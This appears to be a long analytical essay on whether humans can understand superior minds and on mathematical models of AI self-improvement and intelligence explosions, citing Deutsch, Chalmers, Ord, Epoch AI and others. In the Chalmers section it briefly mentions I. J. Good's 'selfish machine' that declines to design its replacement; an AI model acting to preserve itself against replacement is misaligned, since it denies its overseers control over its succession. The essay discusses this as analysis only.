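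The argument about the supernatural depends on too quick a step from "we can't explain it" to "nobody can explain it". No chimpanzee can explain quantum theory, yet quantum theory isn't supernatural. Deutsch can answer that chimpanzees, unlike us, don't create explanations at all, but then his case depends on the claim that this ability is all or nothing, for which he has less support. In the book, he allows that there could be other levels of universality, but says that he knows of no plausible argument for them and "tentatively" assumes that they don't exist.

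The argument about hardware can't fill this gap, because it also applies to chimpanzees. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, the writer Sam Harris (2016) asked whether a superintelligent alien might find us as hard to teach as we would find a chicken. Deutsch replied that a chicken's brain is too small, but he guessed that a chimpanzee's brain has room for the knowledge of how to learn a language, and that a surgeon with fine enough tools could put it there. So an animal can have suitable hardware but never understand quantum theory because it lacks the right program. Human minds might also lack a program, and we can't tell from the theory of computation whether they do.

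The example of numerals has a similar weakness. We can write every whole number with our digits, but we can't write out the square root of two with any finite string of them, so a system can be universal over one range and still miss most of a larger one.

### Questions that may be closed to us

Rees suggested in a lecture that there may be concepts about key aspects of reality that human brains can't grasp, even with a computer's help. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, Rees (2014) nominated the belief in the title when the website Edge asked scientists which idea was ready for retirement, though he thought most fields still had a long way to go. An essay in New Statesman (2010) makes the same comparison with chimpanzees and predicts that attempts to understand very complex systems, above all our own brains, will reach a limit first. It adds that computers may make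 discoveries by brute force rather than insight, which people could then check and use without understanding them.

The chimpanzee comparison shows that a mind can manage quite well in a world it will never understand. It is weaker evidence about humans, because chimpanzees don't know that quantum theory exists, while people can at least name many things they don't understand and work on them for centuries. But if there are questions that no human can even think of, nobody could name those.

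In *Limits of Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin McGinn says he thinks we cannot know, for example, what it is like to be a bat. Physical facts don't depend on anyone's point of view, so we could learn everything about a bat's brain. But he argues that we can know what an experience is like only if we have had a similar one, so no amount of clever thinking will tell us what it is like to locate a moth by its echo.

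This limit depends on how similar two minds are, and greater intelligence doesn't remove it. A superintelligence that had never used echolocation would be no better able than we are to grasp what a bat experiences, and any bat would grasp it better than both. If McGinn is right, minds come in kinds, but these kinds aren't ranks. He also accepts that we could overcome the limit if someone gave us the bat's experiences, which is close to Deutsch's view that new hardware can fill any gap.

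McGinn doubts that minds can keep getting higher and higher. He discusses the Organians, beings in a Star Trek episode who are supposed to be as far above humans as humans are above amoebas, and finds the idea hard to make sense of. There is a limit to how good a checkers player can get. McGinn thinks reality is limited in the same way, so intelligence must stop growing when there is nothing left to grasp. He guesses that humans are already about nine tenths of the way to that limit.

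Checkers supports McGinn's view, since its best human player came close to perfection. But McGinn also lists chess among the subjects in which the Organians probably wouldn't be much better than us, and ordinary computers already play it much better than we do. People who had learned all the laws of nature might still have most of the work ahead of them, like a beginner who has learned the rules of chess in an afternoon. The figure of nine tenths isn't based on any measurement, and McGinn admits that many people find his position incredible.

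Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) complain in *The end of science?* that writers in McGinn's tradition conflate different limitations. The paper distinguishes between representing some part of reality accurately and grasping that representation intuitively. Quantum mechanics illustrates the difference. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects to Deutsch that even most physicists don't understand quantum mechanics and accept it because it works. But physicists found the theory, can calculate with it to extraordinary accuracy, and can teach it. The limit would be much more serious if no human could write down a correct theory at all.

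### When a difference of amount becomes a difference of kind

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does everything a human mind can do but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. Bostrom believes that quality can vary partly because some people lack a single ability while the rest of their mind works normally. People with amusia, for instance, can't recognise simple tunes. If someone can lack the circuitry for music, there may be other circuitry that no human has ever had, and some of it could be far more useful.

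Deutsch's answer to this, as he told Patel, is that any special circuit, whether for love or for mathematical insight, is a bit of brain that exchanges signals with the other bits. A device that computed the same signals could do its job, so a person who lacked the circuit could have it installed. Bostrom wouldn't necessarily disagree. He points out that a fast mind with enough time could design a mind of higher quality, so the two can do the same things in the long run but differ in what they can do directly. Deutsch's claim is about the long run, while most people who worry about superior minds are thinking of a particular time when some minds have the extra circuits and others don't.

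Understanding something "in principle" could also take a very long time. If another mind ran at 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for a brain, a person who worked through one second of its thought on paper, at one step a second, would need about 32 million years. It isn't clear that the person would then understand the thought. One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that the understanding would belong to the person and the paper together rather than to the person alone, just as someone who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese doesn't thereby know Chinese.

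The same commenter agrees that slow upgrades to his brain might let a future version of him understand anything. But that future self might have no way to explain what he understands to the present one, just as the commenter couldn't explain to his kindergarten self what group theory means for semiconductors. The child could learn to move the symbols around, but he wouldn't know what they were for, and if he forgot a rule he couldn't work it out again.

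Limits on memory can have the same effect. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A person can follow why the arrangements matter and can check any one of them, but nobody holds the whole proof in their head. A mind that could hold it all might notice patterns across the cases that we would miss, and use them to find new theorems. This would be a difference of amount, as Deutsch says, but with much the same practical effect as a difference of kind.

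Growing brains seem to have gained a new kind of ability at least once. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram observes that language with a grammar like ours appears somewhere between a cat's number of neurons and a human's, and asks what a brain with 100 trillion neurons might do. Neuron count alone can't explain language, since elephants have more neurons than we do. Even if language came from a gradual increase in brain size, that wouldn't tell us whether still larger brains would gain a comparable new ability.

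The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, makes a blunter objection. Deutsch concludes in his book that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". Häggström replies in the comments on his own blog post that by this reasoning he can't lose to Magnus Carlsen at chess, since both of them are universal explainers. The reply is a little unfair, because Deutsch claims only that people could understand whatever an AI understands, and Häggström could presumably understand why he had lost. But it's a good objection to the word "important", because people can also lose a war while understanding why.

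Harris objected that a mind running a million times faster than ours would do 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that we could catch up while its lead was still only one year, and that the technology behind the lead would also give us faster brains. Harris answered that it might be easier to build a superhuman AI than to connect a brain to one. So far, AI has come first, while brain implants mainly help people with conditions such as deafness or paralysis.

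### Differences between people

People differ greatly in what they understand, which is odd if everyone can understand everything. Patel cited a survey in which 21 to 24% of American adults couldn't reliably do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could learn or invent quantum computing.

Deutsch said that people who can't read a licence could understand quantum computing, unless they have brain damage. He argued that the group is too large for defective hardware to be the explanation, so the difference must be in what they have learned and what they want. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had never wanted to speak foreign languages, but learned them quickly when they had to move abroad. He thinks that people who can't read a licence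 are in effect from another culture, and would have to learn a lot about ours before quantum computing made sense to them.

Patel found it strange that people would choose to score badly on tests and to take worse-paid jobs. He also cited studies of identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, nearly as high as when one person takes the test twice. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unnoticed trait that leads adults to treat them alike, and that this treatment could explain their similar scores. Nobody has identified such a trait, and it would have to work similarly in quite different homes, so genes are the simpler explanation for most of the similarity.

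But the twin studies don't test Deutsch's main claim. They measure how people's scores differ in the circumstances they grew up in, not what a person with a low score could understand after fifty years of excellent teaching or with a brain implant. Deutsch also said that some mental software may be genetic, which makes it a starting point rather than something fixed. History gives his main claim some support, because humans had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years with hardly any technical progress. What people achieve at a given time can therefore be a very poor guide to what they are able to learn.

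Patel's examples do show that people differ enormously in what they can follow within a normal lifetime. If a higher mind set out to teach humanity something difficult, perhaps only a few thousand people would follow it. The rest would have to trust them, as most of us already trust physicists.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess can be used to test whether people can learn from a mind better than their own. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of the self-taught chess program AlphaZero. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces a long list of numbers. The team searched for directions in these numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from plausible lines it rejected, and treated each direction as a possible concept. The later journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge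 Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search for meaningful concepts to looking for a needle in a haystack.

The researchers then discarded most of the candidates. They kept concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. For each remaining concept, they chose positions that illustrated it well and used them as puzzles.

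Four top grandmasters took part. Each first tried some puzzles without help, then studied puzzles alongside AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new ones. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for three players and 16 for the fourth, and the counts in brackets assume those numbers.

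| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, although one solved only one more puzzle and at least one of the concepts didn't get across. Because all four had the lesson, there is no way to tell how much they would have improved from practice alone on this type of puzzle. AlphaZero's move also isn't always the only good one.

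If the gain is real, it is impressive, because the players had to apply the ideas to positions they hadn't seen, and nobody had explained the ideas in words. It is evidence that they could follow the ideas, and even find a little for themselves. This supports Deutsch's view for the concepts that Schut and colleagues tested. But they had selected those concepts partly because a weaker player could learn them. If AlphaZero also had concepts that no human could learn, this method would probably have excluded them at the start.

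Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found signs of less familiar ideas in another program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of its network, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. If a concept is either present or absent, 50% is no better than chance. This shows that the network stops representing positions in human terms, but a grandmaster might still be able to learn the concepts it uses instead. The deeper layers might not even represent concepts, since the last layers of a network have to turn its assessment of a position into a move.

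### How experts have fared with AI proofs

Checking, following and finding are easier to tell apart in the AI proofs of 2026 than in chess. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, had been open for many years when an AI system found a proof on the third day of a run. The proof-checking program Lean has certified it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it. Within weeks, people could follow a proof they had failed to find.

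The 3SUM algorithm that an Anthropic model discovered is even better evidence. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified the model's proof and strengthened the result, which they could hardly have done if they had only checked that each step was valid.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a harder case. Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. So the model did more than finish a plan the experts already had. But Moshkovitz must have followed a good deal of the construction to see that it was new.

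Deutsch might not accept these results as a test of his theory, because he doesn't regard such programs as thinkers. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* describes his response to a test that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed for a future model, GPT-8. Deutsch says nobody can test for general intelligence the way they would test software, because it is mainly about choosing one's own motivations. The models of 2026 mostly worked on problems people gave them.

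But Deutsch also told Patel that nothing less than an artificial general intelligence could have an idea like the smartphone. A completely new construction for a famous problem looks like such an idea. Deutsch could say that the model found it by brute search, as a chess engine finds a move, but then brute search can produce new ideas. If it wasn't brute search, either these models are already partly what he calls people, or the ability to create explanations comes in degrees. If it comes in degrees, he loses his main reason for thinking that nothing could have more of it than we do.

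People may be able to follow even very long Lean proofs, which look like the best candidates for results that people can check but not follow. The Lean version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17.4 million lines, which would take about 600 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. But Lean spells out steps that mathematicians leave out. The OpenAI proof grew from 18 pages to 1.2 million lines, and at that rate the Riemann proof would fill about 260 ordinary pages. The rate probably varies a lot between proofs, but mathematicians have worked through proofs longer than 260 pages.

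Experts may run out of time to study AI's results before the results become too hard for them to understand. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous meetings, but its public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. The committee wrote in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It now limits authors to five submissions and requires a video of an author explaining each one. The video rule would make little sense if the committee thought people couldn't understand AI's results. It responds to authors who haven't tried to understand them and to the shortage of reviewers' time, which is an external constraint.

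There is strong evidence that AI can now find things that the best human experts couldn't, and fairly good evidence that those experts can follow many of them. This fits Deutsch's view better than Rees's. But a mathematical proof is an unusually favourable case, because its author has to break it into steps that each follow from the last. An AI's judgement about which proof to attempt, or about how to run a company, might not break down into such steps. Today's models have also learned largely from human writing, so we'd expect to be able to understand many of their ideas. A mind with a very different history could be harder to understand even if it were no cleverer.

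A failure to understand would be difficult to interpret too. Suppose the best mathematicians spent ten years on an AI proof, with an AI tutor, and still couldn't use its main idea. Rees could say they had reached the edge of what human brains can grasp, and Deutsch could say they needed more time or memory. Testing this would mean giving people more of both and seeing whether it helped. If it never did, that would look like one of Stanisław Lem's barriers. Nobody can yet add much to a brain's working memory, and the proofs from autumn 2026 have been public for only about two months.

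## Models of self-improving AI and where they stop

In 1965, I. J. Good explained how machines could start improving on each other, but not how far they would get. The philosopher David Chalmers divided the argument into steps in *The Singularity* (2010) so that critics could say which one they reject. In the first step, people build an AI about as intelligent as an average human. Soon afterwards, someone extends it into an AI more intelligent than any human. That AI then starts a series of designs that ends in superintelligence, which he describes as a mind at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

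### Can each generation build a better one?

Going beyond human intelligence requires a method of making minds that produces smarter minds as people improve it. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at having them wouldn't make them geniuses. Copying a human brain in software has the same problem, because a more exact copy would be no smarter than the original. Machine learning, the method behind today's AI, is more promising because developers can improve the learning program or train it for longer.

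The last step, from the first superhuman AI to superintelligence, depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. But if the gains start at 10% and halve each time, the total increase is only about 21%.

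Chalmers considers many ways for the process to fail. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation. Some abilities might improve without improving others, for instance if AIs became superb programmers but no better at science or diplomacy. People and AIs might also be able to continue but not do so, because of a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. Good's selfish machine, which declines to design its replacement, is an example. Chalmers thinks unwillingness is the most likely obstacle.

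Of all these, only an upper limit on intelligence restricts what minds are possible. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach such a limit so recently. An intelligence explosion could fail for any of the other reasons even if much more intelligent minds were possible.

As evidence for proportionality, Chalmers pointed out that a relatively small advantage in ability let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries were also more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such machines, so the example may be evidence about design skill rather than intelligence.

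Thorstad's main objection is that an intelligence explosion requires rapid growth to continue until intelligence has risen by several orders of magnitude, a much stronger assumption than rapid growth at the start. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model extended the trend to an infinite population in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children, so rapid growth can end well before it reaches a physical limit.

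Thorstad adds that good ideas get harder to find. For every billion dollars that companies spent on research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also limit how much a whole process speeds up. If nine tenths of the process becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the process is only ten times faster. These are good reasons to ask for evidence that growth would last, but they don't show when it would stop, and we need a model that includes both effects to work that out.

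### The standard growth equation

Most recent models start from an equation for the speed at which ability, A, increases:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The constant k sets the pace, and r determines the shape of the curve. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens when A starts at 1.

| r | Ability at time t | Time for each doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 + kt | Twice as long as the last |
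| 1/2 | (1 + kt/2)^2 | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | e^(kt) | The same |
| 2 | 1/(1 − kt) | Half as long |

When r is below 1, growth never stops but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If r is 2, for example, A passes every finite level before t = 1/k. Ord calls this singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to actually become infinite. The equation would stop being accurate before then, but it could still describe a very large rise.

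To find r for AI research, economists borrow an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for crowding. If researchers duplicate each other's work, twice as many of them make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

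Suppose now that AI does all the research and that A measures how efficiently it runs. A fixed stock of computers, C, then does the work of L = C × A researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for the harder ideas that remain.

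If λ is 0.6, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers and raises their output by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. If β is 0.8, the next doubling requires 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as much research output as the last, so it takes about 15% longer. If β is 0.4, the next doubling requires 1.32 times as much and takes 13% less time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 0.8) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.4 (r = 1.2) |
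| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 doublings (a thousandfold rise) | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| 20 doublings (a millionfold rise) | 101 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |
| Infinitely many doublings | Never | Never | 7.7 years |

A modest difference in how fast ideas run out determines whether a millionfold rise takes seven years or a century. Because A measures efficiency, the growth in this model is in how much research AI can do, not in how intelligent any one AI is. Ord calls this a labour explosion. Real AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, so he treats the model as something like a lower bound.

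### Estimates for AI software

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates the ratio λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The ratio is above 1 exactly when r is. In the table's examples, it is 0.75 when β is 0.8 and 1.5 when β is 0.4.

The best data come from the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers record how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran. The estimated ratio was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, just over one standard error below the threshold of 1. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the central estimates were all above 1, but each relies on a single average growth rate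 and none rules out a value below 1. The ratio for the whole American economy is much lower, about 0.25 to 0.32.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares the recent speed of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers behind it, and concludes that progress is probably faster. If so, λ/β is probably above 1, and software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers once AI took over the research. But their work and Epoch AI's both draw heavily on the same group's estimates, so the two results aren't independent. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also gives estimates on both sides of 1, for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and warns that the measures of both research effort and progress are very imperfect.

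Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles that the simple equation leaves out. A fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training each new AI could take months. They expect both to slow progress but think more efficient experiments and training runs might get around them. Epoch AI is more cautious because hardware and software have improved at similar speeds, perhaps because faster computers let people try more complicated ideas. In that case, software progress might slow down if hardware stopped improving.

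In a later paper, Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten. These are guesses, but they show that someone who expects an explosion can still expect it to be fairly short.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the standard equation, anything faster than exponential growth is singular. Ord shows that this happens only because the equation uses a power of A. He considers a different one:

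dA/dt = k × A × log A

This could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of A. The solution is a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year, A goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, and after four years to 10^16. A eventually outgrows any exponential, but it is finite on every date.

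The difference comes from how the doubling times add up. With the standard equation and r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 2. With A log A, the doubling times are roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Here 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight and so on, so the sum grows without limit and infinitely many doublings would take an infinite time.

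AI doesn't improve smoothly. If its growth did follow a smooth equation, the equation would have to be very finely balanced for growth to be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Almost any extra crowding or difficulty in finding ideas would upset the balance.

### The time each round takes

Each round of AI improvement takes time, because someone has to design a change, test it, and often train a new model before the improvement can help with the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker has a similar delay. If the two are 30 metres apart, the noise grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each louder sound has to cross the gap before the microphone picks it up.

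If each round of self-improvement takes at least a month, an AI can complete at most 120 rounds in ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so the AI's ability after ten years is finite, however large the steps are. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. An AI whose ability squared every month would go from 10 to 100 to 10,000, which is double exponential growth. Its doubling time would shrink towards zero even though each round still took a month, so a falling doubling time doesn't show that ability will become infinite in a finite time.

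Ord proves that growth in separate rounds is singular only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The improvements add up to more than any finite amount.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity even if it adds only 1/n to A, because all the rounds together take about 101 years. The outcome in this comparison depends on how fast the generation time falls, and hardly at all on the sizes of the steps.

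In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published an example of how AI could speed up its own improvement. It assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by human-level researchers. Once AI does the work, each doubling also doubles the researchers' speed, so the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes half a year. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...), by which point infinitely many doublings would have happened.

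Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs at least that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4 years, as before. Every later doubling also takes 1/4 of a year.

| Years since AI took over | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
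| 4 | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 | – | 512 times |
| 10 | – | 537 million times |

A minimum of three months per doubling replaces the singularity with exponential growth that multiplies speed by 16 every year. If physics allowed only 20 doublings, researchers with no minimum would reach that ceiling just before the end of the fourth year, and would have to complete the last doubling in two minutes. With the three-month minimum, they would reach it after 7.75 years. The minimum delays them by less than four years and doesn't lower the ceiling.

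The increasing difficulty of finding new ideas might not stop this process on its own. Thorstad cites a finding that the productivity of research behind Moore's law fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. With one doubling every two years, each doubling would have needed about 14% more research than the last. In Solomonoff's example, each doubling would then take 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, and the series would finish in 4.7 years instead of 4. The time it takes to build factories and make chips is a bigger problem, because faster thinking doesn't shorten it as much.

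Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get close to zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But if the model itself doesn't change, these rewrites probably soon stop producing improvements.

He therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Human research first produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over, the generation time falls towards a limit set by the speed of machines, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches that limit, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before, provided that each round still improves A by the same percentage. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth in this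 phase would be linear. Finally, ability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

Progress could be hard to manage even without any of these phases. If AI made research ten times faster and then sped it up no further, every year would bring a decade's worth of ordinary progress.

### Where growth could level off

Ord lists five places, besides the limits of intelligence itself, where growth could stop in an intelligence explosion. People who discuss such explosions often assume that growth would end only at those limits.

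| Where growth stops | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unfair game and can't predict chaotic events |
| Available resources | The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding to others is slow |
| A type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| A type of software | The best neural network may use its computing power poorly |
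| Training data | Some skills depend on knowledge that nobody has written down |
| The first AI | Its own limitations may stop it before it reaches any of the others |

Two explosions that started from different AIs could therefore end at different levels. Some of these ceilings might be temporary, since growth could start again if people developed another type of chip or collected new data. An AI could also become so large or complicated that each further improvement was harder to manage, which was one of Good's worries in 1962. Growth might then stop long before the AI was the best possible of its kind.

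We can't work out from the growth equations how far present AI is from these limits, which is a question for physics and computer science. But the equations do show that a distant ceiling might have little effect on the early part of an explosion. For example, Ord describes a damping term that starts close to zero and eventually cancels all further growth. Until that term becomes large, the curve looks almost the same as one without a ceiling.

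### What a short record can't show

Nobody can tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth is singular. In Solomonoff's example, the version with a minimum doubling time of three months matches the singular version exactly for the first 3.75 years. Someone who measured computing speeds during that time would see each doubling take half as long as the last and could reasonably expect a singularity three months later.

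In another of Ord's examples, some measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would be finite on every date, even though the rising growth rate looks like singular growth on the standard equation.

Whether growth is singular depends on the entire curve, including levels that no AI has reached. Strong acceleration is some evidence for singular growth and slowing is some evidence against it, but either trend could reverse. Measurements of AI are noisy, and a tiny difference in λ or β near the threshold changes the outcome. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. A company could observe directly whether its training cycle was still getting shorter, even if nobody knew where the ceiling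 was.

### How GATE adds ceilings

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could automate the economy, has limits built in. It first calculates how fast hardware and software would improve without a maximum, using equations much like Jones's. It then multiplies each growth rate by

(log maximum − log current level)/(log maximum − log starting level)

With a ceiling, hardware's rate of improvement is its rate without one multiplied by the share of the possible orders of magnitude that remains. Suppose hardware can improve by six orders of magnitude in total and would gain half an order a year without a ceiling. After three orders, it improves at half the original rate, and after five, at a sixth of it. The first three orders take 8.3 years instead of 6, the first five take 21.5 years instead of 10, and hardware approaches the sixth without ever completing it.

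The model also limits how much computing people can do without overheating the planet. If Q is the amount of computing hardware and M is the maximum, the usable amount is

Q/(1 + Q/M)

Almost all of Q is usable when Q is small, and half of it is usable when Q equals M. The usable total never exceeds M, however much hardware is added. Epoch AI sets M at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, assuming the best possible chips of today's type and 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That much sunlight is about 1,740 terawatts, nearly 14 times the climate limit that Dutil and Dumas calculated, so M may be too high. M could also be too low if people moved computers into space or adopted another type of chip.

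In the model, other costs hold AI back long before it nears these ceilings. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, so rapid expansion is disproportionately expensive. About 30% of existing computing capacity also wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

Users of *GATE* can change the maximum levels for hardware and software. The model can therefore show how a given ceiling would affect growth, but a curve that levels off isn't evidence that such a ceiling exists. It also can't show how far AI might surpass people, because it measures ability by the share of human work that AI can do. Once that share reaches 100%, more computing adds digital workers to the economy but doesn't let them do tasks that people couldn't.

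### Rapid progress without self-improvement

AI can also improve quickly for reasons that have nothing to do with improving itself, such as larger budgets. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two with a number that works like the reproduction number of a disease:

R = χ × a/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and release, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a 1% gain in ability could raise research productivity by 2%, but only 40% of this benefit reaches the next AI, so the real increase is 0.8%. If further progress becomes 0.5% harder, R is 1.6 and each gain leads to a larger one. If it becomes 1% harder, R is 0.8 and the effect of each gain fades.

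In this model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress but doesn't change R. A company could therefore improve its AI very rapidly with R below 1, or have an R slightly above 1 and see hardly any acceleration at first. A steep rise in test scores isn't enough to distinguish these cases, which would require measuring how gains carry over from one development cycle to the next.

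The length of a cycle also limits the speed, much as it does in Ord's model. However much research a company does, gains can multiply by at most R in each cycle. With an R of 1.6 and two cycles a year, gains can multiply by at most 1.6², or about 2.6, in a year.

Burtsev then adds a ceiling for one approach to building AI. Let x be the fraction of the way to that ceiling, and suppose that σ rises as 2/(1 − x). If χ × a stays at 4, then R = 2 × (1 − x). R starts at 2, falls to 1 halfway to the ceiling and continues towards zero. Self-amplification therefore ends at the halfway point, although ability keeps rising for other reasons. New approaches could move the ceiling further away and raise R again, producing a series of explosions with slower periods in between. This resembles the plateaus and jumps that Lem imagined, except that people or AIs could cross each barrier by ordinary research.

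Looking at one company may also give the wrong answer, because companies learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, but each gain at one also produces a gain half as large at the other. Each gain then leads to further gains totaling 1.2 times its size, so the companies together amplify their progress, though neither could alone.

### More researchers or more abilities

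The standard equation treats research as one kind of work, in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that no number of first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can improve by becoming capable of more of them or by becoming more efficient at the ones it already does.

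Getting more efficient and learning new tasks are each not enough alone. If AI gets more efficient but can't learn new tasks, the people who do the remaining tasks slow everything down. If AI learns new tasks but doesn't get more efficient, it has to spread the same computing power over more of them. Tadepalli estimates how well one research task can make up for a shortage of another, which implies a limit on research output for each share of tasks that AI can do. The table shows this limit when computing power is unlimited but the number of people is fixed.

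| Share of research tasks AI can do | Most research possible, compared with people alone |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 6 times |
| 90% | 370 times |
| 99% | 130,000 times |

Thorstad's bottleneck argument gives a tenfold limit for a process that is 90% automated. Tadepalli's formula gives the same limit if tasks can't make up for each other at all, but a much higher one if a surplus of some kinds of research can partly replace others. Automating 90% of research could therefore matter a great deal or fairly little, depending on how well one kind of AI research can replace another.

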